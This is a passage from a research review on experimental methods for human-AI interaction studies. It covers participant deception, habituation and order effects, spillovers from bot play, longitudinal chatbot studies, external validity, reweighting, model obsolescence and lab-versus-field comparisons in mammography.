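Researchers who deceive participants can check whether the deception worked. In *AI Washing*, no participant suspected deception, even when an interviewer asked about it directly. In *A funny companion* (2025), participants read scripted jokes that supposedly came from either an AI or a person, and 63 identified their partner as the researchers had intended. But participants may be reluctant to tell researchers that they didn't believe them. Conversation also makes a machine harder to hide. When Dvorak and colleagues asked 647 people to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones,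 the participants could do so only if they also read the written reasons for the decisions.

These checks cover suspicion within a single study, but they don't address the economists' concern that deception in one study makes participants distrust the next. Collins explains how distrust could spread between studies but doesn't measure how much it does, so the size of the harm remains uncertain. Researchers could measure it by deceiving a random half of a group, debriefing them, and then inviting everyone to an unrelated, honest study. They would need to compare how many people from each half return as well as how they behave, since the most distrustful may stay away.

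Many experiments can avoid the dispute by withholding information without stating anything false. Wang and colleagues did this with the phrase "intelligent machines or humans". The paired decisions in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment are similar, because one of the two decisions really does apply. Researchers can also tell participants the true probability of meeting a machine, as Andreoni and Miller did in a 1993 experiment that March describes. Participants cooperated more when they had a higher chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat.

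A statement can be literally true and still mislead. To compare advice from an algorithm with advice from people without lying to participants, Logg and colleagues (2019) showed two groups the average of earlier participants' estimates. They told one group that it was the output of an "algorithm" and the other that it was an average. Averaging is an algorithm, but Collins doubts that participants pictured anything so simple.

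Language models have weakened the practical argument for fake AI, since researchers can now get a working system for almost any task. Researchers who use a real model lose some control, because they can't fix its exact words in advance. Even with a real model, they still have to deceive participants to study how people behave when they wrongly believe their partner is human.

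## Adaptation over time: learning, order and repeated exposure

A participant who believes a description of an AI at the start of a study may change their mind after ten rounds with it. By then the participant's choices depend on the earlier rounds, and so do the AI's if it learns too. Researchers therefore answer different questions when they measure an effect in the first round, in the last round or as an average over all rounds.

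A learning curve plots performance against practice. People have reached a steady state when more practice no longer changes their behaviour systematically. Carry-over is the influence of an earlier trial or condition on a later one. An order effect is a difference in results that depends on which condition came first.

### How an average can hide a harm

In a hypothetical study, people judge ten cases without an AI and then ten with it. Their accuracy is 70 percent without the AI and 80 percent on the first case with it. But they check the advice a little less carefully each time, and their accuracy falls by 2 percentage points per case, to 62 percent on the tenth. Accuracy over the ten assisted cases averages 71 percent, so the study reports a benefit of 1 point, even though the AI raises accuracy by 10 points on the first case and lowers it by 8 on the tenth.

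Reversing the order increases the AI's measured benefit. Suppose people get 71 percent right with the AI, but after using it for ten cases they are out of practice and get only 66 percent right without it. The study then reports a benefit of 5 points because the AI has made people worse at working alone. Researchers often guard against order effects by giving each order to half of the participants, but here that would produce an average benefit of 3 points, which is still too high.

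### Four effects of repeated exposure

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a study could target at any point in time. The table applies them to the tenth case of the invented study. Its figures are based on the assumptions that people who first get the AI on that case do as well as anyone using it for the first time, and that nine assisted cases lower unaided accuracy to 66 percent.

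| Effect | Who is compared | Size on the tenth case |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on all ten cases, against never | 62 − 70 = −8 |
| Immediate | AI for the first time on the tenth case, against never | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | AI on all ten cases, against the first time on the tenth | 62 − 80 = −18 |
| Skilling | AI on the first nine cases only, against never | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, and the appropriate remedy depends on their signs. If an AI harms people at first but helps after they get used to it, they should practise before using it on real cases. If the benefit wears off, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the advice only where it is most likely to help. A benefit may wear off because people have come to trust the advice too much or because they have come to ignore it. The signs are the same in both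 cases, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews. A negative skilling effect would be evidence of deskilling, the loss of ability that some people fear from long use of AI.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design for estimating all four effects. Some decision-makers always have the AI and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. At each point, comparing people who have just got the AI with those who have never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with those who have always had it gives the habituation effect. The people who have just lost it are used to estimate the skilling effect. Researchers who want only the global effect, or who have few decision-makers, can do better by giving half of them the AI throughout and the other half no AI.

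Many trials instead show the AI's advice on a random selection of each person's cases, which can give the wrong answer even for the global effect. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with an algorithm more often the more of its advice they have seen. Suppose the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time, seeing its advice immediately raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and constant exposure eventually adds another 20. For yes-or-no decisions, each extra point of agreement adds $0.8-0.2=0.6$ points of accuracy in this model, so permanent assistance would eventually raise accuracy by 18 points. If people see the advice on only half of their cases, exposure adds 10 points of agreement instead of 20, and the estimated benefit is about 12 points.

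Wang and Baiocchi call this growing agreement "automation bias", but in their model it helps whenever the algorithm is right more than half the time. They assume that people are equally likely to agree with good and bad advice, so the model cannot represent an expert who is more accurate than the algorithm. In a second model, people lose patience with an algorithm that makes mistakes, and the same kind of trial overstates the benefit.

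The double wedge avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier because each comparison uses only some of the people. In simulations of the first model, where exposure raised agreement by up to 20 points, it estimated the average global effect more accurately only in trials with more than about 175 decision-makers. When the exposure effect was half as large, that threshold rose to about 833. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers.

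That review covered 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial gave some people an algorithm's help more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effect of the help changed with exposure or lasted after the help ended. An AI tool extracted the data, and one researcher checked them and corrected 36 classifications on this question.

The framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If the algorithm learns from each user, a person who starts late uses a different version of it from someone who has used it from the beginning, and the habituation effect mixes changes in the person with changes in the algorithm. This case includes most of the co-adaptation in the cursor games, and Wang and Baiocchi leave it to future work.

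### When the experiment changes the decision-maker

Experimenters choose what share of cases come with advice, and that share may change how people treat the advice. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine this problem using an experiment by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin. One judge decided whether to release people before trial and saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. The usual analysis treats the cases as independent, but a judge who sees the score only half the time and wants to be consistent may largely ignore it.

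In Raji and Liu's simplest model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with is

$$J=b+a\times(\text{share of past cases with a score}).$$

Suppose $b=0.3$ and $a=0.4$, and that in 20 of every 100 cases the score recommends detention where the judge would have released the person. A judge who sees the score in half of the cases follows it in half of these disagreements when it is shown, which adds 10 detentions per 100 cases with the score. A judge who always sees it follows it in 70 percent of them, which adds 14. The trial would therefore underestimate how many detentions the score would add if a court used it in every case.

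Other reactions would bias the result differently. If judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, they may become less responsive as they see more of them, and the trial would overestimate the effect. In that case, the cut-off score for recommending detention also matters, because a lower cut-off produces more warnings. In a third model, judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes.

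Raji and Liu propose assigning scores by judge as well as by case, for example by always showing scores to some judges and never to others. Their proof uses two judges who differ only in their cases. Real judges differ in other ways, so such a trial would need many of them.

Raji and Liu also divided the Dane County cases among simulated judges who followed these models. Changing who saw the score, and how often, changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but very little for white men. Because they programmed the judges' reactions, the simulations show how wrong an estimate could be but not how real judges behave.

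Imai and colleagues tested whether one case influenced another and found no signs that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test changed the order of the cases but not the share of cases with a score, so it could not detect an effect of that share. Randomly assigning judges different shares of cases with scores would test for this effect directly.

### Learning without feedback

An algorithm's mistakes can reduce people's trust only if people find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions, on topics such as physics and probability, with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how this record affected participants' willingness to follow the model.

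When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a model that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, respectively. Participants relied heavily on the model at first and less after seeing errors, with little sign that their trust grew over time. More conversations would therefore not necessarily have made them better judges of the model.

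It is hard to tell from the first two of the four experiments how reliance changed from one conversation to the next, because participants had answered the first four questions confidently and were least sure about the fifth. They may therefore have been easier to persuade on the fifth question regardless of what they had learned. Comparisons between groups on the fifth question don't have this problem.

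### From a bot to the next person

Harrell and Traeger (2025) set out to measure carry-over, which is usually a nuisance, in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*. In two experiments with 4,171 people in total, participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a bot or a person. The partner was always a program, which cooperated every time, never cooperated, chose at random or copied the participant's last move. Participants then played ten more rounds with someone new, whom the researchers correctly described as another participant.

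People who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with the new partner than people who thought their first partner was human. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 percent of the time, that means cooperating about 42 and 53 percent of the time. The first partner's behaviour also affected cooperation with the new partner, to a similar degree whether participants thought the first partner was a bot or a person. In the second experiment, having had a partner who copied their moves made people cooperate more, but this effect disappeared by about the fifth round with the new partner. Having had a partner who never cooperated made people cooperate less, an effect that appeared by the fourth round and lasted.

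The second experiment is the better test. In the first, each participant's new partner always came from the same condition, so two people with bad experiences could reinforce each other. Participants who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner was not real. In the second, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of condition, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

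Their estimates control for how much each participant cooperated in the first ten rounds, but the label had already affected that cooperation. This makes the size of the effect harder to interpret and probably makes it look smaller, because some of the spillover may be people continuing to behave as they had in those rounds. The cause of the spillover is also uncertain. People reported less empathy for a bot, which statistically accounted for part of the effect, but the researchers did not vary empathy independently.

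Participants took about 10 to 13 minutes on average to finish the study. The experiments show that a few minutes with a simple bot can affect how participants behave with a person over the next few minutes. They can't show whether someone who deals with bots every day becomes less cooperative, or learns not to carry over their behavior from bots to people.

### Following people for weeks

Few studies can show how such effects develop. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI advice uses single sessions. The exceptions it cites include a study of chess players, whose progress depended on how they used AI feedback, and a field study of logistics professionals, who came to trust an AI despite recognising its imperfections. The paper points out that such studies track whether people rely on the AI appropriately, but not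 whether they can still reason well without it.

The most useful comparison of short and long exposure comes from a study of AI companionship, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. Another 1,506 people talked to one of these versions once and answered many of the same questions a month later.

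In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, and about half of the change came from people growing to like the cold versions more. A one-session study would have found the large initial preference but missed that most of it faded. This matters for training from human feedback, because developers often collect preferences from single conversations.

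Other effects appeared only with repeated use. After four weeks, people who used a warm version of the AI were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who used a cold one. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was about 1 point and not significant. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people at random to the long or short study. The short group had also gone a month without the AI, so the groups differed in both the number of conversations and the time since the last one. Adding a group that had its only conversation at the end of the month would help separate these two effects.

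Participants also reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the weeks passed, but most of the rise came in the last week. They were about to lose daily access to the model, so some of the rise may be a reaction to the end of the experiment.

Using a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one for four weeks made no detectable difference to emotional health. The 95 percent interval extends only a twentieth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is good evidence that any average effect over a month was small.

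Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so growing loneliness may have led them to use it more.

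*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatbot users with a control group that played word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health over three weeks, though chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two.

Even these studies are short compared with the months over which a habit can form. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support, which found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects. Most of those trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the benefits last.

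### What short sessions do well

Longer studies also have problems that short ones avoid. About 11 percent of participants in the four-week companionship study did not finish, and over a month, friends, news and other AI systems could influence the rest. The cursor game used short sessions, so Chasnov and colleagues could vary the machine's speed while little else in participants' lives changed. They tested the speeds in random order, which kept general practice from favouring any one of them.

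A short session is long enough for some kinds of adjustment. In the wrist-robot study *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, one such adjustment took about 15 seconds. The researchers ran the active and passive phases in both orders and saw similar behaviour, so an order effect is an unlikely explanation. Extending the trial to an hour would add fatigue without providing much more evidence about this initial adjustment.

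People may continue to change, more slowly, after their performance levels off. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* attributes the usual pattern of quick gains followed by a plateau to a limit on how much information the recorded signals can carry. Such a limit would explain why performance stops improving, but people could still change how they achieve that performance, or lose the ability to do the task without the machine.

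Ending an experiment early can even make a theory look better than it is. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites research in which players were closer to the Nash equilibrium when they first met an opponent, then moved away from it as they learned the opponent's habits and exploited them. It also cites a study in which people who played against computers with regular patterns typically gained no visible advantage until they had played tens of rounds. A ten-round experiment might therefore find that people play the equilibrium only because they have not had time to learn a better strategy.

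## External validity: what carrying a result elsewhere requires

External validity concerns whether a result still holds when the people, setting, treatment or outcome changes, as well as when the length of use does. A music service that relied on Cen and colleagues' experiment would change all four of the first group. Its subscribers are different people, they listen while cooking or driving, they never read the study's messages, and the service probably cares more about renewals than about ratings. The result might hold under some of these changes but not others.

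*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that external validity depends on the meaning participants give to the laboratory and their own actions, not on "mundane realism", which is how closely a task resembles everyday life. The cursor game looks nothing like walking in an exoskeleton, but the shift between equilibria could appear in both if people approach both by trying a movement and keeping it when the effort falls. A trial in a working hospital is far more realistic, yet its result may not hold in another hospital with different staff and software.

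Naar (2020), in *Gaming Anthropology*, splits external validity into two questions. Generalizability is whether the same game gives the same result with other people or in other contexts. Parallelism is whether people behave in the game as they do in their daily lives. Naar reviewed studies of games about sharing, fairness and cooperation, and concluded that results do not carry over reliably between populations and that the evidence on parallelism is mixed. The answers can differ because people in two countries might play a game differently, even if it predicts daily behaviour well in each country.

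### The case for artificial tests

Many experimenters think that demands for external validity are often misplaced. Their argument has three steps:

1. A general theory of behaviour also applies to simple, artificial cases.
2. An experimenter can build such a case and work out what the theory predicts there.
3. If people behave differently, the theory is wrong as a general claim.

The bargaining experiments with lottery tickets used this logic. The economist Plott, in *Policy and the Use of Laboratory Experimental Methodology in Economics*, describes experiments as special cases that teach us about theory, which we then use to approach complex cases. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued similarly in 1983 that researchers often use a theory to predict what should happen in the laboratory, without intending to predict life outside it.

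Mook gave two further defences of artificial experiments. They can show that something is possible, even if it rarely happens, as Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment did when a machine drew people towards its own optimum without modelling them. An artificial setting can also make a result more impressive. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had to give both squares the same number of rewards and still got people to favour one, so a machine with more freedom could presumably do at least as well.

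The first step is the weakest, because theorists can restrict what a theory covers. If they say that equilibrium describes only experienced people with a lot at stake, a ten-minute game with flat pay is not a fair test. But they then can't use the theory to predict how a first-time user will respond to a recommender.

### Why behaviour may change outside the laboratory

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) consider a different use of experiments, in which economists measured generosity and fairness in games and concluded that these motives matter in markets and workplaces. That conclusion depends on people behaving similarly in both settings. Levitt and List argue that they don't, because moral concerns, scrutiny, context, stakes and the selection of participants affect behaviour and differ systematically between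 the laboratory and the world outside it.

They express part of this argument as a utility function, which gives the value that person $i$ places on an action $a$:

$$U_i(a,v,n,s)=M_i(a,v,n,s)+W_i(a,v).$$

Here $W_i$ is the value of the money the action brings, and $M_i$ is its moral gain or loss. $v$ is the stakes, $n$ is the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$ is the degree of scrutiny. If an experimenter is watching, $s$ is high and acting selfishly brings a larger moral loss, so people should be more generous than they would be unobserved. Higher stakes should usually give money more weight.

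The evidence that being watched changes behavior is suggestive but disputed. In one experiment that Levitt and List describe, 22 of 48 people in a dictator game gave away at least 3 of their 10 dollars. When the experimenter could not know who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on this result. In another experiment, a picture of eyes on the screen raised the share of people who gave anything from 55 to 88 percent. This makes the webcam picture in Treiman and colleagues' first experiments more worrying, since only participants training an AI saw it.

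Stakes had less consistent effects. In one dictator game, raising the sum from 10 to 100 dollars lowered the median gift from 40 to 20 percent, but in another study there was no perceptible difference between 10 and 40 dollars. Even the direction of the selection effect is uncertain. Levitt and List suggest that volunteers may be unusually cooperative, which would make people in general look more generous than they are. In most of the comparisons in Naar's review, however, students were less generous and cooperative than other adults.

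Context is the hardest factor to control, because participants bring some of it with them. Researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies and found very different behaviour. The Orma, for example, likened the public-goods game to the *harambee*, a collection households make for a school or road, and gave generously.

Levitt and List expect these problems to be worst in games with a strong moral side. Their objections therefore apply most strongly to experiments on fairness towards machines, and less strongly to the cursor game, where nobody else gained or lost from what a participant did. People may still try harder at a cursor task because a researcher is recording it.

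### Camerer's reply and where the two sides part

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises the reply by the economist Colin Camerer, who argued that the features of the laboratory change behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can alter most of them to match a particular setting. He saw no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a setting fail to generalise to it. He also distinguished two views of what an experiment should do. On the policy view, it should help to forecast what will happen in a particular setting. On the science view, it should reveal general principles, and Camerer considered it irrelevant whether the result generalises to the field.

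Levitt and List accept in a footnote that generalizability may not matter for a test of a general theory, and that an artificial environment may be the best place for one. Camerer regards external validity as crucial for policy. Both sides can therefore agree that an experiment must resemble deployment to forecast it, but not to refute a general claim. They still disagree about how much laboratory results usually differ from results in the field. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that nobody can draw strong conclusions about this until researchers have run more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest.

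Kessler and Vesterlund think that Camerer concedes too much to the critics, since a principle that held only inside one experiment would not be general. They propose a weaker standard, on which the direction of an effect should carry over but its size need not. If $X_1$ is the treatment and $X_2,\dots,X_N$ are all the other causes of an outcome $Y$, then

$$Y=f(X_1,X_2,\dots,X_N).$$

The size of $X_1$'s effect on $Y$ carries over only if it does not depend on the other causes and each extra unit of $X_1$ has the same effect. The direction carries over only if increasing $X_1$ always moves $Y$ in the same direction and changes in the other causes do not reverse this. Kessler and Vesterlund knew of no evidence that factors such as scrutiny reverse an effect, although they describe charity auctions whose ranking reversed when people could decline to take part.

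They also think that a treatment with no effect in a controlled laboratory is unlikely to matter in a more complicated environment. That seems too strong for human-AI interaction, because a short experiment may remove what produces the effect. A single conversation with Kirk and colleagues' warm AI had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations had one.

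### Reweighting an average

A common way to forecast an effect elsewhere is to measure it separately in different groups and adjust for how common each group is. If $\tau_g$ is the effect that the experiment found in group $g$, and $p_g$ is that group's share of the target population, the forecast is

$$\tau_{\text{target}}=\sum_g \tau_g\,p_g.$$

Suppose that a company tests an AI assistant on its support staff. The assistant raises the share of problems that novices solve by 10 percentage points but lowers it by 4 points among experts, who waste time checking its suggestions. In an office where 80 percent of staff are novices, the forecast is

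$$0.8\times10+0.2\times(-4)=+7.2.$$

With 20 percent novices, it is

$$0.2\times10+0.8\times(-4)=-1.2.$$

The assistant helps the first office and harms the second, although each person would respond the same way in either office. An experiment with equal numbers of novices and experts would show a gain of 3 points, which is wrong for both offices. The effect becomes negative when novices make up less than about 29 percent of staff, so the result doesn't meet even Kessler and Vesterlund's weaker standard in this case.

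Reweighting can also make a forecast much less precise. Suppose the experiment had 200 people, half of each group used the assistant, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 novices and 100 experts, the 95 percent interval for the first office runs from about 0.7 to 13.7. With 180 novices and 20 experts, the interval for the second office runs from about −15 to +13, because the estimate for most of its staff rests on only 20 experts.

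### What reweighting assumes

In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), a group of academics and technology-company researchers, argue that anyone who applies a result elsewhere should state the assumptions that this requires. They cite, among others, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) and Egami and Hartman (2023), who treat these assumptions formally.

The main assumption is that people in the same group respond the same way in the experiment and in the target. Novices in the second office must also gain 10 points. They won't if their manager pays them by the number of problems closed and they accept every suggestion to save time. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences on a causal diagram by marking each variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. The reweighting formula is valid if the measured groups account for all the marked differences that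 could change the outcome. If they don't, another formula may work, or the diagram may imply that the effect in the target can't be calculated from the available data.

The experiment must also include every group in the target. Chou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that people mostly use to fix routine bugs during a two-week trial, then start using after launch to move whole programs to new systems. Reweighting can adjust for a change in the mix of bugs, but it can't recover the effect on a task that nobody tried, however many bugs the trial included.

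Researchers should group people by something that the treatment does not change, such as experience before the trial. If they instead use how carefully people check the AI's suggestions, the AI may have made some of those people careless, and the simple formula no longer applies. Chou and colleagues point out that people's use of a product also changes over time. Some get better at prompting it, while others give up after a bad start and don't come back when it improves.

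Even if the people match perfectly, the setting, treatment and outcome may differ, so Egami and Hartman treat each as a separate problem. They also note that forecasting the sign of an effect requires weaker assumptions than forecasting its size. A company could be fairly confident that the assistant would help support staff in an office made up almost entirely of novices, without trusting the figure of 10 points.

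### The same games in Japan and the United States

The machine penalty in cooperation games offers a test of whether a result holds for other people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 people from an earlier study in the United States. Each participant played one game once, knowing whether the other player was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

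About a third of the participants played the prisoner's dilemma, and the rest played a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

| Choice | Country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
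| Second player in the trust game | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Second player in the trust game | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |

The trust game provides the clearest evidence, because the second player chose after the first had cooperated. Americans who took the 100 points from an AI therefore can't have been protecting themselves against a partner they expected to be selfish.

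The data from Karpus and colleagues are too weak to support their claim that exploitation of cooperative machines is "absent in Japan". Japanese second players cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less than with people. This difference was not significant, but the 95 percent interval includes both much less cooperation with the AI and slightly more. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed across both games.

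The evidence that the penalty is *smaller* in Japan is much better. In the trust game, facing an AI multiplied the odds of cooperation by 0.17 in the United States and by 0.65 in Japan. The Japanese figure is 3.9 times the American one, with an interval of 1.5 to 10.6. The same comparison was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

Reweighting the American results by age and gender would probably not have predicted this, because the two samples were demographically similar. The forecast for Japan would still have been a large penalty. The usual demographic questions don't measure whatever reduces the penalty in Japan. It may not be a deep cultural difference, since the samples also differ in date and recruitment. The Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021 through a Japanese recruitment site, while the American data come from an earlier study.

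Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. This is a clue that guilt restrained the participants who did not exploit the AI. But those who reported guilt did so after seeing the outcome, and the researchers did not vary guilt, so something else may have restrained the others.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that automated taxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York, if people behave on the road as they did in the games. Their forecast involves a different kind of machine as well as different people. A taxi carries passengers and earns money for a company, whereas the AI in the games earned points that benefited nobody. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are more generous to a machine when a person receives its earnings, so New Yorkers might treat a taxi better than the American results imply.

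### Machines that go out of date

By the time a study appears, its readers may be using a newer AI system than the one it tested. When Barak and Costa-Gomes published their guessing-game study in 2025, for example, the models they had questioned, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, already had several successors. Researchers can check whether a result holds in Japan by recruiting people there, but they can't check whether it holds for an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

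*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes two problems. The first is that a company may update a model during a trial without telling the researchers, so that people who join in the first week receive a different treatment from those who join in the fourth. The second is that even if the model stays the same, the result may not hold for the next version. Researchers can avoid the first problem by fixing the version for the whole trial. This protects internal validity, but the longer the trial lasts, the further the fixed version falls behind the one people use.

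How well a result carries over to later AI systems depends on what the experiment studied. The machine in the cursor game follows a published formula, so anyone could still rebuild it in twenty years, and a new model release will not make the finding that people reach different equilibria at different speeds out of date. A measurement of how often people follow GPT-5.2's advice is more likely to go out of date, because it depends on how accurate, fluent and persuasive the model is, and a new version may change all of these at once.

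One partial solution is to repeat the experiment with other models. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), which uses AI agents to forecast how demanding people will find a task, ran its main experiments on Gemini 3.1 Pro alone to protect internal validity. It then repeated one of them with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 and found the same trend. This suggests that the trend is not specific to one model, but it is little evidence about later models. The paper calls for "futureproof" evaluations that hold up as models, prompts and users change.

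Another approach is to find out which properties of a system produce the effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predictive models based on such properties for studies of harmful uplift, the extra capacity to cause harm that a person gains from an AI. As a harmless example, suppose one assistant is right 70 percent of the time and raises users' accuracy by 4 points, while another is right 80 percent of the time and raises it by 7. A straight line through the two results predicts a gain of 10 points from an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time. This prediction could easily be wrong, because people may stop checking once errors become rare, and the new assistant may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

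Keeping the old models available would not solve the whole problem, because people change too. A trial compares people who have an AI with people who don't, and what the second group can do depends on the tools and habits of its time. Someone who reran a 2023 trial with the original model would be testing it on people with years more experience with chatbots.

### What the 2026 guidelines ask researchers to report

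The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are mostly general good practice, but several concern how far a result can travel. They ask researchers to:

- define the population by its expertise and its experience with AI, and report how well the sample matches it
- measure both characteristics before assigning treatments, so that they can compare effects between groups
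- describe the setting, including how closely anyone supervised participants
- state the conditions under which nobody should extrapolate the findings.

The paper also provides a template for stating results, covering the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The result of the support-staff trial might then read: "Among support staff, half of them novices, two weeks' access to this version of the assistant raised the share of problems solved by 3 points (interval −2.5 to 8.5), compared with no AI." The template ends with a clause noting that claims beyond this scope require more evidence. The claim that "AI makes support staff more productive" omits several of these details, including the size of the effect, the comparison and the period.

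Under the principles that accompany the 33 guidelines, researchers should disclose the AI's model, version, settings and prompts, but none of the guidelines themselves is devoted to recording which version people used. Two years later, these may be the most important details in the paper, because without them nobody can work out how the tested system differs from the current one.

Some of the requirements also conflict. The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. At that threshold, a trial needs about 335 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 200 at the usual threshold of 0.05. By the guidelines' rule of thumb, testing whether the effect differs between groups takes four times as many people, or more than 1,300. Reweighting depends on those group effects, but a trial of that size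 usually takes longer to run, and the AI may be out of date before it ends.

The guidelines come from a workshop paper, and no standards body has adopted them. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that AI systems change too fast for traditional experiments to keep up.

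## Laboratory and field results compared

Researchers can test directly whether a controlled result carries over by studying the same question in real work. They have done this, more or less closely, for mammogram reading, pretrial risk scores and programming. In most of these comparisons, the studies differed in more than their setting, so a gap between their results isn't necessarily due to the laboratory setting.

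### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

In breast screening, radiologists look at mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Their sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and their specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic ($P=0.035$) and differed less from one another there.

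Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that these radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Losing that source of information could help explain their laboratory results, so the results don't establish that radiologists take less care when no patient depends on them.

Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers each reread about 200 mammograms from their own past work. Five did so twice, at least four months apart, once at their workplace and once in a laboratory set up to resemble it. Both times, they could consult each woman's earlier mammograms, as they would in the clinic. The other five read in the laboratory without the earlier images.

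The researchers measured agreement with the original decisions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 at the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory. A separate group who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves only slightly more, at 0.77. Moving to the laboratory added little to radiologists' ordinary inconsistency, and in this case the laboratory result was close to the workplace result. Without the earlier images, agreement fell to 0.69.

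These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is. For two readings, a score of 0.5 on this scale means no relationship, and 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.44. Agreement also varied between readers, so the result holds better for the group than for individual readers.

The readers also tended to find more cancers in the tests than they had in the clinic, but the difference was not significant. The researchers consider several explanations, including closer scrutiny, but their choice of cases could produce the same pattern. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity on these cases was set at about 50 percent. Some of the misses were probably lapses that the reader would not repeat, so sensitivity would tend to rise on a second reading even in the clinic. The separate group, whose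 past mistakes did not affect the selection, found 70 percent of the cancers in one of these sets.

Where participants do the task may have little effect by itself. *Radiologist Self-training* compares 562 readings of Australian test sets, some done at workshops and some at radiologists' workplaces, and reports no significant overall difference between the two settings.

Average performance can carry over from the laboratory to the field even when individual scores don't. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017), 83 radiologists read test sets of about 110 mammograms and found 72 to 83 percent of the cancers, depending on the set. The radiologists who had read the same mammograms in the clinic, mostly different people, had found 73 to 83 percent.

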